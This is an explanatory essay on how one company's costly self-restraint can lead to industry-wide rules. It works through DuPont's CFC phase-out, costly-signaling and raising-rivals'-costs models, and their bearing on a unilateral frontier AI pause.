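# When One Company's Costly Self-Restraint Led to Rules for Its Whole Industry, and What That Implies for a Frontier AI Pause

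## How one firm's restraint can become a rule for all

In 1975 DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans), promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase them out entirely. In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed in London to end production by 2000, which covered DuPont's competitors as well.

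Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont's pursuit of its own economic interests played a large part in shaping the London agreement, together with public alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Whenever an industry-wide rule follows one company's self-restraint, the same question arises of how much the company contributed to the rule. Self-restraint here means stopping or limiting something profitable before any law requires it. An industry-wide rule is a statute, regulation, treaty or binding settlement that later requires the same of the company's competitors, including those that never volunteered.

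### From one firm to the whole industry

The process usually starts when a harm becomes known, for example when scientists publish a finding or customers die. Every firm that sells the product then has a reason to wait. The first to stop loses sales, and its rivals can cancel some or all of the benefit by making or selling what it gave up.

If one firm stops anyway, its competitors have to choose between following it, taking its customers and fighting on. Officials, who had probably heard from every producer that the product was indispensable, now see that one producer is prepared to do without it. That is easiest to believe when there is a substitute, a product or method that meets the same need without the harm.

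Quitting also gives the firm a motive to ask for a rule it might have opposed a year earlier, because it loses money for as long as its competitors carry on. In some cases the firm may have planned this from the start, since it can gain from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

A firm's restraint need not lead to a rule. Officials may decide that an industry already cleaning itself up needs no law, and some firms restrain themselves in the hope of that outcome. Restraint meant to prevent, delay or weaken a rule is called preemption. In its first months, preemption can be very hard to distinguish from restraint that leads to a rule, because in both cases the public sees a company giving something up and presenting itself as responsible.

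In the United States, it could be illegal for competitors to agree among themselves to stop. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts ordinarily condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without weighing the reasons for it. Even when a court does weigh the reasons, safety is a doubtful defence. The Supreme Court, for example, rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. A firm that stops by itself runs little legal risk because it has agreed with nobody. The risk also largely disappears if a statute orders everyone to stop, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A rule therefore binds unwilling firms, and it may also be the only legally safe way for willing competitors to stop together.

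Felstead writes about artificial intelligence, where this is now a practical question. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In a unilateral pause, one such developer stops training or releasing more capable models while its competitors continue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that a unilateral pause is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the developer resumes training if nobody follows. Whether one company's costly restraint has ever led competitors and lawmakers to act bears directly on which of them is right.

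### Why an expensive act persuades

DuPont's 1975 promise was a conditional pledge, a public promise to stop if a stated condition is met. Such a pledge costs nothing when the company makes it, and can cost nothing for years. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the company stood by its pledge and that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. (Greenpeace quotes the letter in *Du Pont*.) The phase-out DuPont announced later that month put a whole line of business at stake, and people took it far more seriously.

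The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic behind that difference in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, an employer cannot tell more productive workers from less productive ones before hiring them. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer, and workers in the other are worth 2. Both groups can buy education, but a quantity *y* costs the less productive workers *y* in money and effort and the more productive workers only *y*/2. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

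Nobody will get more education than *y\**, or stop partway to it, because the extra earns nothing. Everyone therefore picks either zero or *y\**. Less productive workers stay at zero if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be more than 1. More productive workers choose *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be less than 2. If *y\** is 1.5, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 with the diploma and 1 without it, while a more productive worker ends up with 1.25 with the diploma and goes to college. The employer's guess about diploma holders turns out to be correct, and the system keeps itself going.

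If *y\** is 0.5, a less productive worker who buys the diploma ends up with 1.5, so everybody buys it. An employer who pays 2 for it soon discovers that it doesn't distinguish between workers, just as a promise that is easy to make doesn't distinguish between the companies that make it.

The same arithmetic applies to companies. Suppose two companies make a chemical suspected of causing harm. One has a replacement nearly ready and would lose $20 million by stopping production. The other has no replacement and would lose $100 million. Suppose also that a reputation for responsibility among regulators and customers is worth $50 million to each company. If a press release is enough to earn that reputation, both companies issue one and a regulator can't tell them apart. If they can earn it only by stopping production, the company with the replacement stops and comes out $30 million ahead, while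 the other would end up $50 million worse off and keeps producing. The regulator can then infer from the shutdown that the first company does have a replacement nearly ready.

A costly signal is an act that people find credible because a firm without the stated conviction or ability would not pay for it. Expense alone is not enough, because Spence states that a signal separates people only if it costs the less capable more. If quitting hurt both chemical makers equally, they would make the same choice, and the regulator would learn nothing about how they differ.

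This also limits what anyone can conclude from a firm's sacrifice. Quitting may cost a firm less for very different reasons: it has a substitute, it sincerely expects the product to do terrible damage and bring lawsuits, or the product was hardly making money any more. Lee Thomas, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called DuPont's 1988 announcement an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available soon. He drew a conclusion about what chemists could do. He already knew about the danger, and had been saying publicly in 1986 that society could not afford to experiment with the atmosphere.

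Two features of Spence's model need care when the signaller is a large company. First, his job applicants enter the market so rarely that they have no reputation to protect, whereas DuPont had to face the same regulators and senators year after year. Breaking a promise to them would have hurt its reputation, so its pledge had some credibility, though less than an action would have. Second, any *y\** between 1 and 2 works equally well in his example, so the model doesn't determine how much a firm must give up before officials believe it. That depends on what officials have come to expect, and a higher threshold costs the sincere firm more without giving officials any more information.

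### The five main cases

DuPont announced its CFC phase-out in March 1988, and in June 1990 the London amendments to the Montreal Protocol made a phase-out binding on all parties. In October 1982 Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles of the painkiller Tylenol after someone put cyanide in capsules and killed seven people around Chicago. The next month the US Food and Drug Administration ordered tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter medicines. In April 1990 StarKist, a leading American seller of canned tuna, gave up tuna caught by methods that kill dolphins, and a US law passed that November defined "dolphin safe" for tuna labels. In May 2000 the manufacturer 3M said it would stop making PFOS, a very persistent chemical used in stain repellents. The United States began restricting PFOS in 2002, and the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants restricted it worldwide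 in 2009. In March 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the major American cigarette makers, settled lawsuits that the others were still fighting, and in November 1998 the big companies signed a settlement with 46 states that restricted their marketing.

### Four tests of cause

In all five cases the restraint came before the rule, but that does not prove that the restraint caused the rule. New evidence can push a company and its regulators in the same direction. A company can also see a rule coming and stop early to get the credit, in which case the expected rule caused the restraint. Either could explain DuPont's announcement, which came less than a week after an official scientific panel reported unexpectedly large ozone losses. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont officials knew the findings would soon speed up regulation.

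Political scientists have a method for such problems, process tracing, in which they search the record of a single case for evidence that one explanation predicts and its competitors do not. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, treats it as a fundamental tool of qualitative research and stresses that the researcher has to establish the sequence of events with care. Four questions put the method to work on each case:

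1. Timing: did the firm act before the rule was already under way?
2. Content: did lawmakers write the firm's own practice into the rule?
3. Testimony: did officials or competitors say that the act changed what they did?
4. Counterfactual: would the rule probably have come anyway?

A firm's restraint must come before a rule to have caused it, but coming first is only weak evidence that it did. If officials had already drafted the rule, the firm cannot have started it, though it may still have hastened or toughened it. In the case of CFCs, whether DuPont's phase-out came first depends on which rule one means. The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, committing themselves to halve production of certain CFCs, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). DuPont announced its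 phase-out six months later, too late to have caused that commitment but more than two years before the London amendments.

Similarities between a law and a company's earlier policy are better evidence of influence when the shared details are unusual. Any legislature worried about a poisonous product might ban it, so a ban that resembles a company's withdrawal is weak evidence. If the law uses the same specific threshold, deadline or wording that one company had chosen for itself, coincidence is hard to believe. Even then, the drafters may have influenced the company, if it talked to them first and shaped its policy to suit them.

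A statement from a minister or regulator that "we acted because they did" comes closest to what researchers call a smoking gun. BetterEvaluation, a resource on evaluation methods, defines this as evidence that strongly supports an explanation if found but only weakens it if absent. Its absence is unsurprising here, since few officials like to say that a company led them. Testimony can also be biased. Officials may flatter a firm whose cooperation they still need, and competitors tend to belittle it, as Mike Harris of the British CFC producer ICI perhaps did when he said of DuPont's announcement that it had long been clear CFCs would go. Testimony is strongest when it goes against the speaker's interest or comes from a private document that nobody expected to publish.

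The hardest question is whether the rule would have come without the firm, because nobody can observe the 1980s without DuPont. The best available evidence is indirect: how far along the bills or negotiations were, whether a court had set a deadline, and what governments did about the same harm where no firm had moved. Often, a rule might still have come, but later or in a weaker form. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), an INSEAD business-school case study, credits DuPont's decision with accelerating the industry's transformation, which is a more modest claim than having caused it. Maxwell and Briscoe hold that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary to the treaty. If they are right, evidence about DuPont alone could not settle the question.

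Looking only at cases where a rule followed a company's restraint also creates a bias. If a hundred companies give something up and lawmakers follow five of them, those five alone will make self-restraint look like a powerful way to bring about rules. A fair count would include the cases where no general rule followed and those where a company's restraint helped prevent one.

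## DuPont and CFCs: a dominant producer changes sides

### What CFCs do to ozone

Chemists at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They were cheap to make and, unlike earlier refrigerants, not poisonous. Over the following decades manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean metal parts for electronics.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen makes them dangerous much higher up. James Lovelock, a British scientist, built a device sensitive enough to detect traces of CFCs, and by the early 1970s he had worked out that almost none of the billion or so pounds released so far had left the air. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed what would happen to them. The gas drifts up into the stratosphere, where sunlight is harsh enough to break it apart and release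 chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen that absorbs ultraviolet light. In its simplest version the reaction has two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the Earth's surface, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops and marine life. CFCs already in the air keep rising into the stratosphere after production stops, which is why the journalist Eugene Linden later wrote that the rescue of the ozone layer may have come too late.

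### The 1975 promise and the aerosol ban

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. DuPont and other companies put $3 million to $5 million into university research on the Molina–Rowland theory, and DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results.

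DuPont's request for more time included a conditional pledge. On 30 June 1975 it advertised in the *New York Times* that if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone loss, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." The pledge did not specify a date or an amount of ozone loss, and it left DuPont to judge which evidence was reputable. Greenpeace notes in *Du Pont* that about two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale". Meanwhile, a DuPont spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

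Johnson Wax, one of the industry's customers, had already gone further. The company was the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, and in June 1975 it announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs in its products. The trade press reported this a week before DuPont's advertisement appeared. Other large consumer companies did the same as Johnson Wax, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

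Federal officials still hesitated. A government task force put off its decision until the National Academy of Sciences finished a study, and in July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down a request from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, because it saw too little evidence of harm. In September 1976 the Academy confirmed the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. A month later two agencies proposed a phase-out anyway, and in March 1978 the government banned CFCs as aerosol propellants.

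Johnson Wax plausibly helped bring about a rule. It acted almost three years before the ban, and demand for CFC sprays was already falling when the agencies went ahead against the Academy's advice on timing. The most obvious other explanation is the Academy's confirmation of the science, which came only weeks before the proposal. Aerosols were also easy to regulate because spray cans work with other propellants.

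The ban hurt American producers more than it hurt their competitors. European governments rejected the American approach, and companies such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market. Their factories were now too big for the remaining demand, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

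Some officials concluded that acting alone had been pointless. An internal Reagan administration paper, now online at the Reagan Library (2024), said the earlier American action "did not produce a reduction in CFC emissions" and predicted that another attempt in 1987 would do no better. By DuPont's figures, however, world production fell after 1974, stayed below that year's peak through 1983 and was back at the old level by 1986. The American ban and the milder measures elsewhere probably held production down for about a decade, until growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for the lost aerosol use.

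### Support for a limit, 1986–1987

In 1980, after an Academy report predicted that ozone would fall by 16%, EPA proposed to regulate other uses of CFCs and eventually ban them. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the plan. The lobby soon had little to do, because two more Academy reports, in 1982 and 1983, lowered the predicted loss to between 2% and 4%, and the new Reagan administration disliked the idea of further rules. DuPont also stopped funding its research on replacements.

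In 1985 British scientists discovered that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring. No model had predicted this. In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist hired a few years earlier, reran the calculations assuming that CFC production would grow. Almost every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. EPA officials were saying in public that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and Steed expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first.

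Joseph Glas, the director of DuPont's Freon division, set out a new position in a statement the company circulated in September 1986. He still saw no immediate danger at current emissions. But he said that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to do so, and he thought it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" in the meantime. DuPont would support a United Nations protocol to do this. Glas added that replacements could be available in volume within roughly five years if there were an incentive, which neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

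Glas asked governments for a limit without offering to cut DuPont's own output. This was not yet self-restraint, but it did split the industry. Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, a study of how firms shaped the treaty, that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the united corporate front against international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont as more careful. In their account, it tried to persuade the other members of the Alliance and held back its own statement until the Alliance had announced a change of policy. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted a limit only if it left them room to grow.

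The negotiations went further than DuPont wanted. EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 fell between these positions, committing parties to cut production of the main CFCs to half of the 1986 level by 1998. DuPont supported it on condition that the terms gave European producers no advantage. The company also preferred a compromise treaty to the stricter and faster domestic rules it feared, partly because a moderate rule for everyone might prevent a severe one for American companies alone.

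### Twenty days in March 1988

Some American politicians thought from the start that the treaty was too weak. Members of Congress called for new negotiations in November 1987, and in February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. The company had promised nearly thirteen years earlier to do so if the evidence justified it.

In his reply of 4 March, Heckert told them that DuPont stood by the pledge and that dramatic cuts were unnecessary. He applied the pledge to "fully halogenated" CFCs, the most damaging kind, and accepted that DuPont would have to stop making them if their use threatened health. His argument against cuts depended on the narrow claim that nobody could measure how much CFCs contributed to any change in ozone that scientists had observed.

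By then that was hard to maintain for Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, the day of the signing in Montreal, a NASA aircraft flew from Chile into the ozone hole with instruments to measure ozone and chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reaction above. C&EN (1988), the magazine of the American Chemical Society, reported that as the plane entered the hole, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level while ozone fell sharply. A scientific conference confirmed the expedition's findings in November. Heckert could still say that the flights did not measure ozone losses over the places where most people live.

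Later in March, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists working with the World Meteorological Organization, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only well into the future. DuPont's McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry, so he was closer to the evidence than anyone at a competing producer.

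The Senate approved the Protocol by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March (Voteview roll-call database, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). After the panel published, McFarland and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and management agreed within days. Malloy, a vice-president for external affairs, argued that another producer would announce its withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the largest share of the credit. On 24 March, twenty days after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

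The Los Angeles Times noted in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* that DuPont would stop producing CFCs only as substitutes became available, and that it gave no timetable at first. Glas, the division's director, later wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, a policy journal article, that the company was committed to finishing by the turn of the century. He urged governments to ratify the Protocol quickly and start reviewing it immediately with further steps in mind. The treaty was not yet in force because it needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, as Reagan noted on 5 April (Reagan Library, 1988).

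How much DuPont was giving up is uncertain, because estimates of the market vary. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7 billion a year, and Greenpeace quotes Glas speaking of $3 billion worldwide. An environmental newsletter by Peter Montague, *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, put DuPont's share of world production at 20% to 25% in late 1986. If its share of sales was similar, the two higher estimates imply a business of roughly $540 million to $750 million a year. Maxwell and Briscoe give no figures for DuPont's margins, but they describe the business as only marginally profitable. They write that the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had not been "highly profitable" since the late 1970s and that large customers received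 substantial discounts.

### From the phase-out to London

Companies that used CFCs reacted at once, some with alarm. All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American factories had made the year before contained CFCs, and appliance makers were already worried about a 50% cut. Other companies moved faster than DuPont. In April 1988, fifteen makers of foam food packaging announced that they would convert by the end of the year. In August, Kevin Fay, the head of the Alliance, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*) that the industry had "a very strong recognition" that it needed new compounds.

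The American government changed its position in September, when Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called for a complete phase-out and said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988). European countries and the United States agreed on faster cuts in March 1989. Developing countries objected because they did not see why they should pay for expensive replacements to fix a problem that others had made. Industrialized countries consumed more than 80% of the world's CFCs.

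The parties met in London to settle this. The richer countries promised both a fund to help with the costs and easier access to the new technology, but they refused to force companies to license it. On 29 June 1990 the meeting adopted an amendment, which President Bush (1991) sent to the Senate with his *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*. The amendment and the adjustments agreed at the same meeting set a schedule for ending CFC production by 2000.

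In 1991 DuPont executives took new Arctic measurements to the EPA administrator, William Reilly, and encouraged him to shorten the American phase-out timetable. That October the company moved its deadline for CFCs forward to 1996, and its deadline for halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, to 1994. Reilly warned the same day that the government would seriously consider earlier dates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). In February 1992 Bush ordered American production to end by 31 December 1995.

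### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it reversed its position because the science had changed. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Heckert recalled that the company had declined to act on speculation but did not hesitate when hard evidence appeared. The dates partly support this account. The Senate's vote and the panel's report both came between DuPont's refusal and its reversal, and the report was the one that bore directly on Heckert's objection about measurement. Bedsole's testimony is weaker evidence than it seems. Management had already thought through the commercial side in 1986, so one would expect no talk of money that week whatever the motive was.

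Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's real decision came in 1986 and was largely commercial. DuPont was making little money on CFCs and expected to sell the replacements at five to ten times the price, in a market that would exist only if governments created it. Glas spoke openly of a "tremendous market potential" in the coming regulation. Mostafa Tolba, who had headed the United Nations Environment Programme, said much the same of the whole industry and added that CFCs had lost their patent protection. But expiring patents cannot explain the timing. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part, and *Freon Easy*, in Phoenix New Times, reports that the original Freon patent ran out in the 1950s.

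Commercial motives explain DuPont's actions in 1986 better than its actions in March 1988. A company planning a profitable switch would want a slow and orderly one, which is what DuPont had argued for. In March 1988 it had no finished substitute. Its main candidate for refrigeration needed at least five more years of safety tests, and Steed told the Los Angeles Times that a promising replacement for a cleaning solvent had recently turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. By telling customers that CFCs would disappear, DuPont also gave them a reason to look elsewhere. Electronics companies changed to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

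DuPont's announcement seems to have been a major shift, although Mike Harris of ICI saw none and Maxwell and Briscoe think the phase-out merely accelerated what DuPont had begun two years before. The announcement left DuPont's customers, who had been its political allies for more than a decade, worried about supplies for equipment worth billions of dollars. DuPont also refused a request and granted it twenty days later, which a company would not usually do if it saw the change as a routine next step.

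Greenpeace sees the whole history as calculated delay. Its evidence includes a 1979 DuPont statement that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion, the creation of the Alliance, 1987 testimony to Congress that no crisis demanded unilateral regulation, and a 1992 advertisement in which DuPont promised to end sales as soon as possible, but only in developed countries. Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large corporations, compared the defence of CFCs to DuPont's earlier defence of leaded petrol. Even INSEAD's case study, which treats the 1988 decision as historic, describes almost two decades of "tergiversation" before it.

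The charge that DuPont was trying to delay regulation fits its conduct from 1975 to 1985 well, although the Academy's estimates of the danger really were falling when the company gave up its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. The charge is hard to apply to 1986, when a company that only wanted to put off regulation could have stayed with the Europeans and opposed the treaty.

No single motive explains both the letter of 4 March and the announcement of 24 March. From 1986 onwards DuPont had an attractive way to leave the CFC business, but it was in no hurry to do so. The panel's findings then made waiting indefensible and stricter rules likely, as DuPont's managers understood. ICI and Atochem could read the same findings, but DuPont acted on them first, probably because it had the least to lose by doing so.

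### Did the phase-out cause the rules?

DuPont's announcement came after Montreal and before London, so the only treaty rule it could have helped cause is the complete phase-out agreed in 1990. The best evidence from timing that it did is Thomas's change of position. Before Montreal, EPA had wanted a phase-out. It settled for a 50 percent cut, then reopened the question six months after DuPont's announcement. But members of Congress had asked for a stronger treaty four months before it.

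The content of the rules is weaker evidence of DuPont's influence. DuPont's target of the turn of the century matches London's deadline of 2000, but negotiators tend to choose round dates anyway, and EPA had earlier demanded a ten-year phase-out that would have ended at about the same time. The American deadline of the end of 1995 is close to DuPont's revised date of 1996, which no treaty had yet required. DuPont had lobbied for a faster schedule and, a few months before Bush's order, adopted one of its own. But new ozone measurements preceded both announcements, and the order came a week after NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration warned of serious new damage.

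Officials mostly credit the science. A Clinton White House account attributes the treaty's reassessment, and so the London schedule, to the Ozone Trends Panel. Thomas's remark about an "unmistakable signal" shows that DuPont's announcement changed what he thought was feasible, and the EPA gave the company an award for protecting the ozone layer in 1990, but neither is a statement that governments acted because DuPont had. Scholars give industry more credit. Maxwell and Briscoe call its position critical to the London revisions, and Falkner argues that chemical companies set the terms because governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves. A 2025 review, *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credits scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and technical innovation.

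A complete phase-out would probably still have come without DuPont's announcement. The panel would have reported the same losses, the Senate had just approved the treaty with no votes against, and the Protocol already provided for periodic reassessment. But governments in 1988 would have lacked the largest producer's public admission that the world could do without CFCs. A year or two of argument over whether substitutes were possible could easily have pushed the deadline past 2000.

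DuPont's September 1986 statement supporting limits on CFCs may have mattered more than anything else the company did, even though it was only a change of lobbying position that cost almost nothing, and DuPont went on making CFCs. It came a year before the treaty, while the Reagan administration was still divided and some of its officials distrusted EPA's plans. If the largest American producer had told those officials that limits were unnecessary and substitutes impossible, they would have had a strong argument against signing. Instead, the industry conceded that it could develop replacements in about five years. Without DuPont's change of position, the world could plausibly have had no binding limit in 1987, although the treaty might have succeeded anyway because the ozone hole had alarmed the public and EPA was threatening rules of its own.

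## Why a firm can profit from a rule on its rivals

DuPont's managers expected to sell replacements for CFCs at several times the old price if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. Most firms lose money when a rule raises their costs, but a rule that covers a whole industry also raises the market price, so a firm whose own costs rise only a little can earn more than before.

### How a higher cost can raise profits

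Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) treats raising competitors' costs as an antitrust problem and compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its smaller competitors give up. Predatory pricing is risky because the large firm loses money faster than its victims and may never recover it. Raising competitors' costs is safer because they cut their output straight away, which lets the large firm charge more or sell more. It profits even if nobody goes out of business.

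Salop and Scheffman point out that a compulsory product standard can shut competitors out while costing the firm behind it almost nothing. Wages can also be used against rivals. In *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak name a 1968 study by Oliver Williamson, prompted by a lawsuit against an American mining company, as one of the earliest examples. In Williamson's account, an industry-wide wage contract hurt small producers more than large ones because the small producers relied on labour and the large ones on machines.

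Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and a "competitive fringe" of firms too small to influence the price. Each small firm produces until its next unit would cost more than the price it could get. The dominant firm supplies whatever customers still want:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here D(p) is what customers buy at price p, S(p, a) is what the small firms supply, and *a* measures how far the dominant firm goes in raising costs, for instance how strict a standard it obtains. A larger *a* makes the small firms produce less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell the same quantity at a higher price. A larger *a* may also raise the dominant firm's own costs. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

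How far the price rises also depends on customers. The dominant firm recovers its extra costs easily if they will keep buying at a higher price, but if they would leave at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the strategy fails.

### An example with two firms

Suppose A and B are the only makers of a solvent. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output. A unit costs either firm 20 to make.

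A's profit is (100 − qA − qB − cA) × qA, where cA is its cost per unit. Whatever B produces, A does best with qA = (100 − cA − qB)/2, and B reasons in the same way. Solving the two equations together gives

qA = (100 − 2cA + cB)/3

At that output, A's margin on each unit equals the number of units it sells, so its profit is qA². When both firms have a cost of 20 per unit, each sells 26.7 units at a price of 46.7 and earns 711.

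Now suppose that the solvent poisons rivers, and that a cleaner process would cost A 25 per unit and B 40.

| Situation | A's cost | B's cost | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the dirty process | 20 | 20 | 46.7 | 711 | 711 |
| A alone restrains itself | 25 | 20 | 48.3 | 544 | 803 |
| A rule binds both | 25 | 40 | 55.0 | 900 | 225 |

If A cleans up alone, its profit falls by 167 and B's rises by 92. If a rule then forces B to follow, the price is 8.3 higher than at the start and A's cost only 5 higher, and A also sells more. In the formula for qA, A's cost has twice the weight of B's, so A profits from a rule only if its cost rises by less than half as much as B's.

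A has to decide before it knows whether a rule will come. Let *p* be the probability of a rule if A restrains itself, and suppose for now that there will be none if it does not. Restraint pays if

900p + 544(1 − p) > 711

which means that *p* must be above 47%. If the rule had a 20% chance anyway, A could do nothing and still expect 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × 711 = 749, because sometimes it would get the rule without the sacrifice. Restraint then pays only if it lifts the chance of a rule above 57.5%.

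That threshold is higher, but A now needs to raise the rule's chances by only 37.5 percentage points, down from 47, because it runs less risk of being stuck alone with the higher cost. If the rule already had an 80% chance, adding a little over 9 points would be enough. Firms with modest influence therefore have most reason to restrain themselves when a rule is already likely. This makes it harder to establish cause, because such a firm will often act shortly before a rule that would have come anyway.

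### Why a regulator would respond

The example takes *p* as given, and Salop and Scheffman likewise say little about why a government would agree to burden the competitors. Denicolò's *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008) explains this without assuming a corrupt or foolish government. In the model, officials want what is best for society but, unlike the firms, do not know what cleaning up would cost. A firm that does more than the law requires can show officials that the cost is bearable.

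A and B can illustrate his argument. Suppose the cleaner process adds either 5 or 12 to A's unit cost, and always 15 more than that to B's, but only the firms know which. The solvent does 900 worth of damage a year. Counting both firms' profits and what customers lose through the higher price, a rule would cost society 707 a year in the cheap case and 1,105 in the expensive one, so it is worth having only in the cheap case. The officials think the expensive case is more likely, so they would not regulate without more information.

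A cannot change their minds by talking, because it would call the process affordable in either case. Under a rule it would earn 900 if the process is cheap and 765 if it is expensive, and both are more than the 711 it earns now. But it can switch to the cleaner process and wait for a rule. Each year of restraint before the rule costs A 167 in the cheap case and 363 in the expensive one. Each year under the rule then earns it an extra 189 in the cheap case and 54 in the expensive one. After one year of restraint, a firm with cheap technology would therefore recover its loss in about eleven months, while a firm with expensive technology would need almost seven years.

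If everybody expects the rule to last three years, only a firm with cheap technology will switch early. Officials who see firm A switch can conclude that the process is cheap, and they regulate. Spence's condition for a costly signal holds because switching costs more for a firm without the cheap technology.

If a rule lasts much longer than the early cleanup that prompted it, a firm with expensive technology has a reason to clean up early too, so that officials will think its technology is cheap. In the outcome Denicolò finds most reasonable, such a firm does this some of the time, and officials who see a firm clean up early regulate only some of the time. As a result, they sometimes impose a rule whose costs exceed its benefits. Real rules often last for decades, so a short sacrifice by a firm that would gain from a rule is weak evidence that its technology is cheap, though a longer sacrifice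 is stronger evidence.

Denicolò calls the conditions for this restrictive. The firm must gain from the rule, the rule must be worthwhile only if compliance is cheap, officials must be too pessimistic about compliance costs to act unprompted, and the firm must care enough about later profits. He thinks the oil company Arco met these conditions in California. Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state's air regulator to consider it as the basis for its 1996 standards, which the industry association strongly opposed. A 2005 study by J. Brown found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened, which suggests that Arco may have gained at its competitors' expense. Denicolò's other example, DuPont, fits less well because in March 1988 it had no finished substitute for its main refrigerant. Officials saw a commitment to stop making the refrigerant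 rather than a cleaner process already in use.

*Inducing Innovation in the Environmental Technology of Oligopolistic Firms* (Innes and Bial, 2002) models two polluting firms that compete on price. The firm with lower costs can take the whole market by charging just under what the other needs to break even, so its profit on each unit is the gap between their costs. If one firm discovers a cleaner technology and reveals it, and the government then tightens the standard, the other firm's costs rise more and the gap widens. The innovator therefore reports its discovery voluntarily, even though it must also meet the stricter standard.

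The prospect of widening that gap can even lead firms to spend more on research than a discovery is worth to society. Innes and Bial would correct this with a strict standard for the innovator, a laxer one for its competitor, and an emissions tax set below the damage the pollution does. The competitor's standard would still be at least as strict as it would be without any discovery. The right combination gives the innovator exactly what society gains from its discovery.

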